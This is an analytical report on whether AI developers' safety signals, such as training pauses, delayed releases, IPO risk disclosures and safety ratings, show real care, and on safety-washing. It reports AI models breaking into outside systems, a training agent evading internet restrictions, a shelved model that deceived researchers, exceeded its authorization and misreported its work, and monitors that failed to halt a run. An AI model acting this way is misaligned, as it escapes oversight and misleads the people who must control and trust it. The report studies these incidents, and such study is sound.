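A delay can distinguish careful developers from careless ones if it ends only when the developer has met a standard. A delay of fixed length often costs both the same amount and so fails to distinguish them.

Suppose a developer promises to wait until outside testers confirm that it has fixed a particular fault. Each month of delay costs any developer $30 million in lost sales, and customers' trust is again worth $100 million. A careful developer already has most of the necessary controls, so it needs only one month and loses $30 million. A careless one needs four months and would lose $120 million, more than the trust is worth.

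In discussing OpenAI's pause in August 2026, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Outsiders then need to know what the bar was and whether the developer met it.

### Claude and the GPT-4 system card

Toner also co-wrote CSET's 2023 report on costly signals, which contrasted Anthropic's release of Claude with OpenAI's release of GPT-4. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a race among technology companies. CSET argued that by waiting for another company to offer a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to cause. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment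 cost, which the sender pays over time.

CSET thought OpenAI's signal, the system card for GPT-4, was useful to researchers but did less to convince a wider audience because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Few people noticed Anthropic's signal, a delayed release, because the company had explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website.

The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is not clear-cut. OpenAI had also held back GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, for about seven months of testing and adjustment. Outsiders could not try Claude in 2022, so they could not tell how good it was or how much money Anthropic was giving up. Anthropic was a young company with little experience of selling products, and nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, so a company in its position might have waited even if it cared nothing about safety.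 CSET itself warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which led to the company's first pause. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company halted research runs immediately after the incident if they allowed its most advanced models to execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

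OpenAI's second stated reason for slowing down was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. But OpenAI was also rewriting that framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, so outsiders had no settled standard for judging whether it resumed too early. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the largest run restarted on August 28.

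The announcement gave no start or end date for the two-week pause, and customers would hardly have noticed it. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on September 3. Franzen (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AGI era* that OpenAI presented the model as the likely beginning of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its systems further. It also abandoned the model involved, which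 may have been expensive, depending on how much it had already spent on training.

The incident cast doubt on the safeguards OpenAI had announced in August. Under those safeguards, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a high-priority alert within 30 minutes. In September, the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

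The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives October 1 as the end of the pause. The pause lasted at most eleven days, because that count starts on the day of the incident and OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run. OpenAI kept releasing products to customers, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the incident.

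On October 23, OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had asked teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, and that the agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, so outsiders can confirm that OpenAI did at least some of the testing it described.

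Outsiders can confirm much less about the repairs. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses they had found over the summer in its production safeguards, but the two organizations said they had not verified this. Some secrecy is reasonable. Altman promised as much transparency as possible, but said other companies should decide whether to disclose flaws that OpenAI's agents had found in their systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

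### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Gangwar, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests.

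A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade than under the October plan. OpenAI lost any extra sales GPT-6.1 would have brought in over that time. That loss was probably far less than the value of the whole product, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio, an outside tester, received access to GPT-6.1's successor on October 26, before its release, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the outer safety filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. So OpenAI used some of the time before release to fix a safety problem, though a different one from those that had stopped GPT-6.1.

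The original faults may not have gone away. GPT-6.2's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had given a similar fault as one reason for holding back GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, not with GPT-6.1, so the new model may still be much better than the one OpenAI shelved, but OpenAI evidently did not wait until the problem had disappeared.

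### Anthropic's paused training environments

In February, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, but it still stopped some work that summer. In July, it discovered that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, says the company then paused outside parties' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks.

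By the time of the post, both kinds of hacking test and most of the training had resumed. Anthropic was keeping some high-risk environments paused until staff could review them or it could install a better monitor, and it gave no date for resuming them.

Anthropic's own account was the only public evidence of the pause's length and scope, although the company planned an independent review of the incidents with METR. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already disclosed its own pause. Once one developer gets credit for a pause, its rivals have more reason to disclose theirs. Anthropic's customers, like OpenAI's, saw no interruption, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

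### Other reasons to stop

Fear of legal trouble could explain much of what both companies did in the summer. A developer whose models have just broken into other companies' systems would struggle to defend rerunning the same tests unchanged. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* reports that two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Another break-in could have frightened away those customers and new investors, so even a careless company in Anthropic's position might have paused.

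The most convincing commercial explanation for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is that the model wasn't ready to sell. A business that asks an agent to update a spreadsheet doesn't want it to open other applications without permission and then give a misleading account of what it did. Customers would discover many such faults, so even a developer interested only in profit would want to fix them. The decision is therefore better evidence that OpenAI tests its products than that it would give up money to protect outsiders.

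A shortage of computing power is a less persuasive explanation for a pause. Pausing a training run can free chips to serve paying customers, which makes the pause cheaper than it looks. In 2025, computing accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, so the savings could be considerable. But OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors, an expense that a company would be unlikely to take on if it mainly wanted to save computing power.

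A developer can also attract attention by calling its model dangerous. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. The decision brought OpenAI a great deal of press coverage and cost it little revenue, since it had no commercial product to delay at the time.

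Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was similar in some ways to the GPT-2 decision. *The Deferral Trap* says Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model but did not intend to release it to the public. The company gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defenses before others developed similar hacking abilities. A general release would probably have earned more, so this decision was more expensive than the one about GPT-2. But Anthropic also showed potential customers that it had an exceptionally powerful model.

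Publicity is a weaker explanation for the 2026 pauses, because the companies had to admit that they had failed to contain their models. It is weakest for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's stated reason was that the model did not follow instructions, which makes the product look bad.

### What a pause after an incident reveals

Suppose there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones. In a given year, models from 10 of the careful developers and 40 of the careless ones break into someone else's systems. Nine of those 10 careful developers then pause, but so do 20 of the 40 careless ones, because customers and officials are watching. News of a break-in lowers the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 20 percent. A pause then raises it to 31 percent, while carrying on as before lowers it to 5 percent. The pause should reassure customers somewhat, but they should still trust the developer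 less than they did before the break-in.

Both companies admitted to weaknesses that existed before they paused. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every run in which models used tools. In its hacking tests, Anthropic had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic's earlier restraint is better evidence of care. In April, about three months before it discovered the break-ins, it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of them. In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat, and the model attacked outside systems in simulations, which suggests that such problems matter. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security,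 reliability and privacy work and paused development of most new product features.

No public scandal had forced the April freeze, so Anthropic could have avoided it more easily than the summer pauses. But Anthropic described the freeze only in the August post, alongside its account of the incidents, so customers could not use it as a signal when it happened. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem in future by recording such decisions at the time and publishing them later.

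## Whether customers and investors reward safety signals

A safety signal helps a developer only if it leads customers to buy more or pay more, or investors to invest more. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in late 2025 that she expected the market to reward safe AI. Some evidence supports this where a fault would hurt the buyer, but there is much less for hidden safety work that mainly protects other people.

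### Why a business might pay for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In its example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. If one does, the agency suffers a damaged reputation or a fine, while the provider loses nothing. But agencies will pay a higher fee for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for an accident.

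The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each agency then negotiates its fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. More data makes accidents rarer, but each extra batch helps less than the last. The provider's data helps every agency, but it is less relevant to an agency's work than the agency's own data.

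A simplified version with ten agencies shows the main result. Each unit of data costs $1 million, whoever collects it. For each agency, n units of the provider's data replace √n units of its own, so 25 units replace 5. Every agency wants the equivalent of 8 units of its own data and collects whatever is missing. Each agency splits its savings from the provider's data equally with the provider.

| | Provider collects | Worth to each agency | Each agency adds | Total cost |
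|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider maximizes its own profit | 6.25 | 2.5 | 5.5 | $61.25 million |
| Provider and agencies maximize joint profit | 25 | 5 | 3 | $55 million |

Moving from the first row to the second would cost the provider $18.75 million and save the agencies $25 million. But the provider would get only half of that saving in higher fees, so it stops at $6.25 million. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates alone.

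Here the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the shortfall. Safety suffers if the agencies add no data of their own. The paper also finds that competition usually leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. And the provider invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token (a small unit of text), because a token fee raises the cost of every sale and leaves less profit to share. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage-based pricing, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

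All of this depends on the agencies knowing how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee. Otherwise the fee couldn't depend on the investment, and the provider would save $6.25 million by collecting nothing. An agency that wrongly believed the provider had collected 6.25 units would still add only 5.5 of its own, so it would end up with 5.5 instead of 8. A false safety claim that customers believe can therefore be worse than no claim, because it leads them to relax their own precautions.

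A travel agency can protect itself fairly well against this by asking the chatbot a thousand questions about cancellations. But it cannot test whether the provider contains its unreleased models, and collecting more data would not make up for poor containment. The model explains why businesses would pay for safety they can measure, but they cannot measure most hidden safety work.

It also leaves out most harm to outsiders. If bad advice costs a traveler $1,000 and the agency $50 in lost goodwill, the agency will pay to prevent only the $50 loss. The paper's main welfare measure does not count direct harm to consumers, and the analysis excludes catastrophic risks. An appendix adds consumer harm and finds that it does not always justify more investment, because safer chatbots lead agencies to sell more, and more sales mean more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

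Making the provider liable may not help either. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider passes the cost on in higher fees and nobody's investment changes. New liability, for harm that neither side previously paid for, can increase investment if training can prevent most of that harm.

### What buyers say and what they pay

In a 2023 study by Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 180 participants were willing to pay a significant premium for internet-connected home devices whose labels described better security and privacy practices. People often tell researchers that they would pay for safety, but this result is more convincing because the study gave participants a financial reason to state their true valuations.

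The result suggests that a trustworthy label could also help sell an AI product, at least if the label covers something the buyer worries about personally, such as who can read her conversations. The accuracy labels in the AI lemons experiment worked for a similar reason, since a better system improved the participants' own decisions.

Safety work that protects people other than the customer may be harder to sell. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered MIT students a pizza in exchange for their friends' email addresses. Even students who had said they cared about privacy readily gave up the addresses. A customer faces a similar choice between a slightly better coding assistant and one whose developer takes more care to stop criminals from misusing its models.

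Business buyers also say safety matters to them. In 2024, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 technology decision-makers at American companies. As reasons for switching models, 46 percent cited security and safety, 44 percent price and 42 percent performance. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which sells itself as the safer choice, so it had some interest in this result. The survey answer also combines security with safety, so it could include a bank that switched because it feared a leak of customer records, which doesn't show that the bank would pay for research on deceptive models.

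Businesses reward some audits when they buy. Many will not sign a contract with a software company until it produces a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's examination of the company's controls over customer data. Buyers need the report because a leak would also harm them, and their managers can show it to the board if something goes wrong. Purchasing rules would have to require an audit of catastrophic risk in a similar way before it could have the same effect.

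Large customers would have the most influence. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months. A customer of that size can pay someone to read an evaluator's report, while a person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot will probably never read one.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

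Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could also drive away military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

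Consumers reacted within a day. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of Claude rose 51 percent on February 28 from the day before, while uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent.

These figures measure what people did, so they are better evidence than a poll, but the app is free to download. They also cover a single weekend. Claude had already been climbing the rankings since Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, and some of the new users were probably punishing OpenAI more than rewarding Anthropic. Paid subscriptions are better evidence than downloads, and Anthropic said its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, but much of that growth came before the dispute.

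Business customers seem to have been more cautious. Anthropic's executives told the court that some had paused negotiations or asked for an easier way to cancel, and that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year. The executives had reason to emphasize the losses, because they were trying to show that the government had harmed Anthropic. Still, a company that sells to the military had an obvious motive to avoid a supplier the military had blacklisted, even if its managers admired the supplier's principles.

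The worst of those fears did not come true. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Nobody can tell from these totals whether the dispute helped or hurt, because Anthropic's products also improved enormously. A better test would compare military contractors with similar companies that had no government business, before and after February 27.

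Even customers who switched because of the dispute may not have been rewarding hidden safety work. They could read about the two exceptions in a newspaper and decide whether they agreed. Someone who opposes mass surveillance can prefer Anthropic without having a view on how well it contains its models. A careless developer whose founders held the same political opinions could have refused the same contract and lost the same revenue.

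The refusal is some evidence that Anthropic will keep a promise when doing so is expensive. But in the same week, Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the old pledge to pause unilaterally. That change concerned catastrophic risk much more directly than the Pentagon contract did, yet people were still downloading Claude in record numbers.

Expert reviewers were also less impressed by Anthropic's military record than the new users were. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that a panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, criticized the company in July for "questionable military engagements". It cites media reports that the US government had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Krishan (2026) writes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Dario Amodei did not know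 how the military had used the system in one reported case in Iran, but maintained that the reported use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

### Sales after the summer's break-ins

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026, and both companies disclosed this publicly in July or August. If customers cared a great deal about containment, we would expect some to have left.

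Anthropic's revenue instead rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, according to The Tech Portal. That was slow by the company's standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. He also mentions Claude Fable's retention of customers' data, users' dislike of several Opus models, and possibly the season, but not the break-ins. He thinks Anthropic did badly that quarter compared with OpenAI, although OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was the more notorious incident.

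Sales might have grown faster without the incidents. Many business customers have contracts that last a year or more, and moving a large system to another supplier takes time. Both companies also released stronger models during the quarter. The figures do rule out a mass departure of customers, and they are consistent with customers choosing mainly on performance.

Customers may also have thought switching would not help. If the two leading developers have both had break-ins, a hospital gains little safety by moving from one to the other. A developer with an unusually good record could attract such customers, but it would have to persuade them that it had prevented incidents rather than kept quiet about them.

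### A prospectus with 93 pages of risks

Investors received far more written information than customers did. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that might resist shutdown, and of damage that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover. An earlier draft devoted 80 of its 261 pages to risks, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the section grew by 13 pages but fell from 31 to 28 percent of the document.

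An investor might take such frankness as a sign that a company is careful. *Safer AI through more powerful models?* in The Business Times quotes Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which had already invested in Anthropic, praising Anthropic's "unique set of disclosures". But US securities rules require companies that offer shares to the public to describe the material risks of buying them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks.

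Listing risks also protects the company. Investors can sue over a prospectus that misleads them or leaves out something important, and courts are much less sympathetic to those who lost money in exactly the way the document warned about. Lawyers therefore prefer to list too many risks rather than too few.

This protection is worth more to a careless developer than to a careful one. In the earlier example, lawsuits would cost the careless developer $80 million on average and the careful one $8 million. If a thorough list of risks cut both figures by a quarter, it would save the careless developer $20 million and the careful one $2 million. A signal should instead cost the careful developer less or benefit it more.

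The section's length may also mislead people about its tone. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company, though journalists found the warnings startling. In his view, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A company that wants to sell $80 billion of shares has good reason not to emphasize how much profit it would give up.

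The draft prospectus gave no figures for spending on safety research, The Indian Express reported. Such figures would have been more useful than warnings. Investors who bought shares in the offering could sue over a false figure without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A figure in the prospectus would therefore have been more believable than the 6 percent share of research computing power that Anthropic reported in a blog post.

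Investors learn more from specific statements about the past than from general statements about the future. The warning "Our models could gain access to other companies' systems" applies to every leading developer. An account of how often this had happened, how long each case lasted and who noticed it would let investors compare developers.

### What Anthropic's share price can show

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its range of $70 to $78. This valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026). The same day, about 80 researchers, executives and academics published a statement calling Anthropic reckless (The National, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next morning.

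Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17 percent above the offer price, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026). Finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (2026) reports that they had fallen to about $78 three trading days after the debut. By December 3, they were at around $121. *Prediction* attributes the fall to worries about AI spending and a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, which hurt AI shares in general.

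The successful sale shows that a public commitment to safety does not put investors off a fast-growing company, but not that they paid extra for the commitment. Testing that would require comparing Anthropic with a company that had the same products and no safety mission. Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares, and a price above the expected range would not rule that out.

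Analysts have concentrated on growth, costs and valuation rather than safety. Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan, who valued the shares at $92, told The National that Anthropic must keep growing fast while paying for extremely expensive models in an uncertain market. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* mentions an estimate that the price makes sense only if revenue reaches about $1 trillion within a decade. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research came closer to safety, but he was interested in its effect on the business, as investors normally are. He told the Los Angeles Times that investors should ask what "model misbehavior" means for Anthropic's ability to grow.

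Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They work out how a company's share price normally moves with the market, then check whether it moved differently when some news came out. In 2004, Huseyin Cavusoglu, Birendra Mishra and Srinivasan Raghunathan used this method on companies that announced security breaches and found that they lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days. So investors punish some failures of care, particularly when they expect customers to leave or sue.

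The same method would reveal little about AI developers so far. Anthropic's shares were not trading in July when it discovered the break-ins, and OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027. Google and Meta are listed, but their share prices depend heavily on advertising. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, so the fall is better evidence of how they react to competition than of how they react to safety problems.

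Anthropic has since provided one small test of whether investors reward safety signals. Amodei said the company had postponed the main training run for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve safety and security. The shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30, when the postponement was among the latest news about the company.

On the same day, investors were also reacting to a higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue, to news that index funds would have to buy the shares, and to a wider recovery in AI stocks, so their response does not show that they welcomed the delay. MarketBeat, whose reports are automated, labeled the delay negative news in one item that day and neutral in another.

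The delay's effect on the share price may also have been too small to see. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $8 billion in six weeks. Losing all of that would cost it less than 1 percent of its market value, and a six-week delay to one model would probably cost much less unless a rival used the time to pull ahead. An effect of that size can't be detected in a share price that can move 15 percent in a day for other reasons. A fall in price after a single delay would have been equally hard to interpret.

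Share prices could reflect the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws quite accurately and still leave out the danger that worries safety researchers most, which is that AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. Investors therefore have no financial reason to prefer whichever asset, or whichever developer, is less likely to cause it.

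### The AI Safety Index

Few customers or investors have time to compare safety frameworks, audits and system cards themselves, but ratings give them a ready-made comparison. The best known is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gives developers letter grades.

Seven AI researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies for the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, using public information and the companies' survey answers. They looked at risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the highest scores.

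| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | not given | F |

Anthropic led in five of the six categories. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. No company received an A in any category, and the reviewers considered the industry's efforts against existential threats entirely inadequate.

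A simple grade can change behavior. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants' inspection scores improved. But the county's inspectors visited the kitchens, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers mostly judged what companies had written about themselves. The institute's index therefore has many of the same weaknesses as the signals it summarizes, and a developer could score well by publishing an excellent policy even if it ignores that policy.

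A developer that discloses little will get a low grade, whatever it does in private. Four companies did not answer the survey, including all three that received failing grades. They may have stayed silent because they had little to report. Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach, which is to release models that users can download and modify. This objection has some merit, since a company cannot monitor how people use a model on their own computers. But releasing a model this way also makes some safeguards easier to remove, so a low grade may still be fair.

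Combining six categories into one grade also hides differences that matter to particular readers. If the categories count equally, a developer with a C (2.0) in all six has the same average as one with an A (4.0) for information sharing, governance and safety frameworks and an F (0) for the other three. A bank worried about paperwork might prefer the second developer, while someone worried about catastrophe should probably prefer the first. Letter grades can also exaggerate small gaps. OpenAI missed a C+, which is worth 2.3 on the usual American scale, by 0.02.

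Readers may also confuse a company's rank with its safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found the four top-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. If every developer lowers its standards at about the same rate, the ranking stays the same, and the top company can still advertise that it came first.

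The index is more useful to buyers who read the category grades and reviewers' comments than to those who look only at the ranking. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, evidently does not regard first place as an endorsement, since he co-signed the statement calling Anthropic reckless the day before its shares began trading.

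## Whether competition turns safety signals into safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a developer or product as safer than the underlying work justifies. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how little it harms the environment. When customers, investors or safety-index reviewers reward signs of care, a developer can earn the reward either by doing the unseen safety work or by producing the signs without it. Companies in other industries have had the same incentive for decades, and some of those industries' certificates ended up doing more harm than good.

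### Error, weak work and safety-washing

A developer can make a false claim about safety without safety-washing. Suppose it tells customers that a filter screens every request, and an engineer later finds that the filter has missed some for months. The claim was an error, but it becomes safety-washing if the developer keeps repeating it after the discovery. Weak work isn't safety-washing either if the developer describes it honestly, as when a start-up admits it has run only three tests.

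A company can safety-wash without saying anything false. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) sorts exaggerated claims about AI by their counterparts in greenwashing. One type is publishing an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, much like a sustainability pledge from a company that changes nothing. Another is leaving out known failures. The typology helps people recognize such practices, but Elsayed has no data on how common they are.

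Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word more narrowly, to mean misrepresenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They blame corporate public relations, researchers who want grants for safety work, and a habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research. Of these, only corporate public relations comes from competition for customers.

### Three routes to safety-washing

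A signal can stop working when it becomes cheaper to imitate. In the earlier inspection example, looking careful was worth $100 million, and the signal cost a careless developer 2.5 times as much as it cost a careful one. That ratio can shrink as consultants sell ready-made policies, staff move between companies and AI models learn to write convincing safety documents.

| Careless developer's cost for every $1 a careful one spends | Smallest signal that separates them | What the careful developer has left |
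|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $40 million | $60 million |
| $2.00 | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1.25 | $80 million | $20 million |
| $1.00 | none worth sending | nothing |

Careful developers must send larger and larger signals to set themselves apart from less careful ones, until doing so is no longer worth the money. Both types then send the same signal, and customers cannot tell them apart. Nobody gains much from the signal at that point, but a developer that drops it looks worse than its rivals. This may have partly happened with safety frameworks. Having one was unusual when Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, but California now requires one from every large developer, so customers can learn only from what a framework contains.

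A second way competition can lead to safety-washing is through measurement. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on skills that the test leaves out.

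A hypothetical developer has 100 safety engineers and can't quickly hire more. One team improves the model's scores on published refusal tests, and the other works on containing models during testing, work that customers can't see. Either team, with n engineers, saves the developer 10√n million dollars a year by preventing incidents. The developer therefore assigns 50 engineers to each. Customers then start choosing models by their refusal scores, which doubles the value of the first team's work to 20√n million dollars a year. The developer now earns the most with 80 engineers on refusals and 20 on containment.

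By the same square-root measure, the refusal team achieves 26 percent more than before and the containment team 37 percent less. If both tasks protect people equally well, total protection falls by about 5 percent while the published scores improve. The loss is greater if containment protects people more than refusal does.

Safety work that customers can see crowds out work they can't see only if engineers are scarce. A developer that could hire as many engineers as it liked at a fixed salary would enlarge its refusal team without taking anyone from less visible work. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so some crowding out seems likely at AI developers, although nobody appears to have measured it. Susan Feng Lu found direct evidence of crowding out in American nursing homes. After the government began publishing certain quality measures in 2002, homes improved on those measures and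 got worse on unpublished ones.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests rewarding measured work less strongly, or giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A developer could follow the second suggestion by giving its containment team a separate budget that doesn't depend on anyone's test scores. Customers would still need a way to confirm that the budget existed.

The third route starts with a certificate that almost any developer can get. Say it costs $10 million. A developer that customers already trust gains only $5 million by displaying it, while one with a poor reputation gains $40 million, so only the second developer buys it. Customers who understood this would treat the certificate as a warning, but developers with poor reputations still buy it because many customers don't understand this.

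### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without one. TRUSTe sold the seal to sites that met its privacy requirements, but those requirements did little to screen out bad sites. Edelman compared certified sites with others using data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software visited sites, downloaded their programs and registered a separate email address with each one to see which sent spam. About 5.4 percent of TRUSTe's sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the other sites he examined. The gap remained among complex commercial sites, so it didn't arise simply because sites that sell things both want seals and have more opportunities to misbehave.

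Nearly 95 percent of the certified sites still passed SiteAdvisor's tests, which looked for spam and harmful downloads, not quite what TRUSTe certified. But the seal was a reason for visitors to be more wary of a site. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it advertised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

In the same data, sites certified by a competing seal, BBBOnline, were slightly more trustworthy than average. BBBOnline checked a company's complaint record and had stricter admission standards, so a dishonest site had more trouble getting certified. It also certified far fewer sites, which may be why the laxer seal was better known.

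### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

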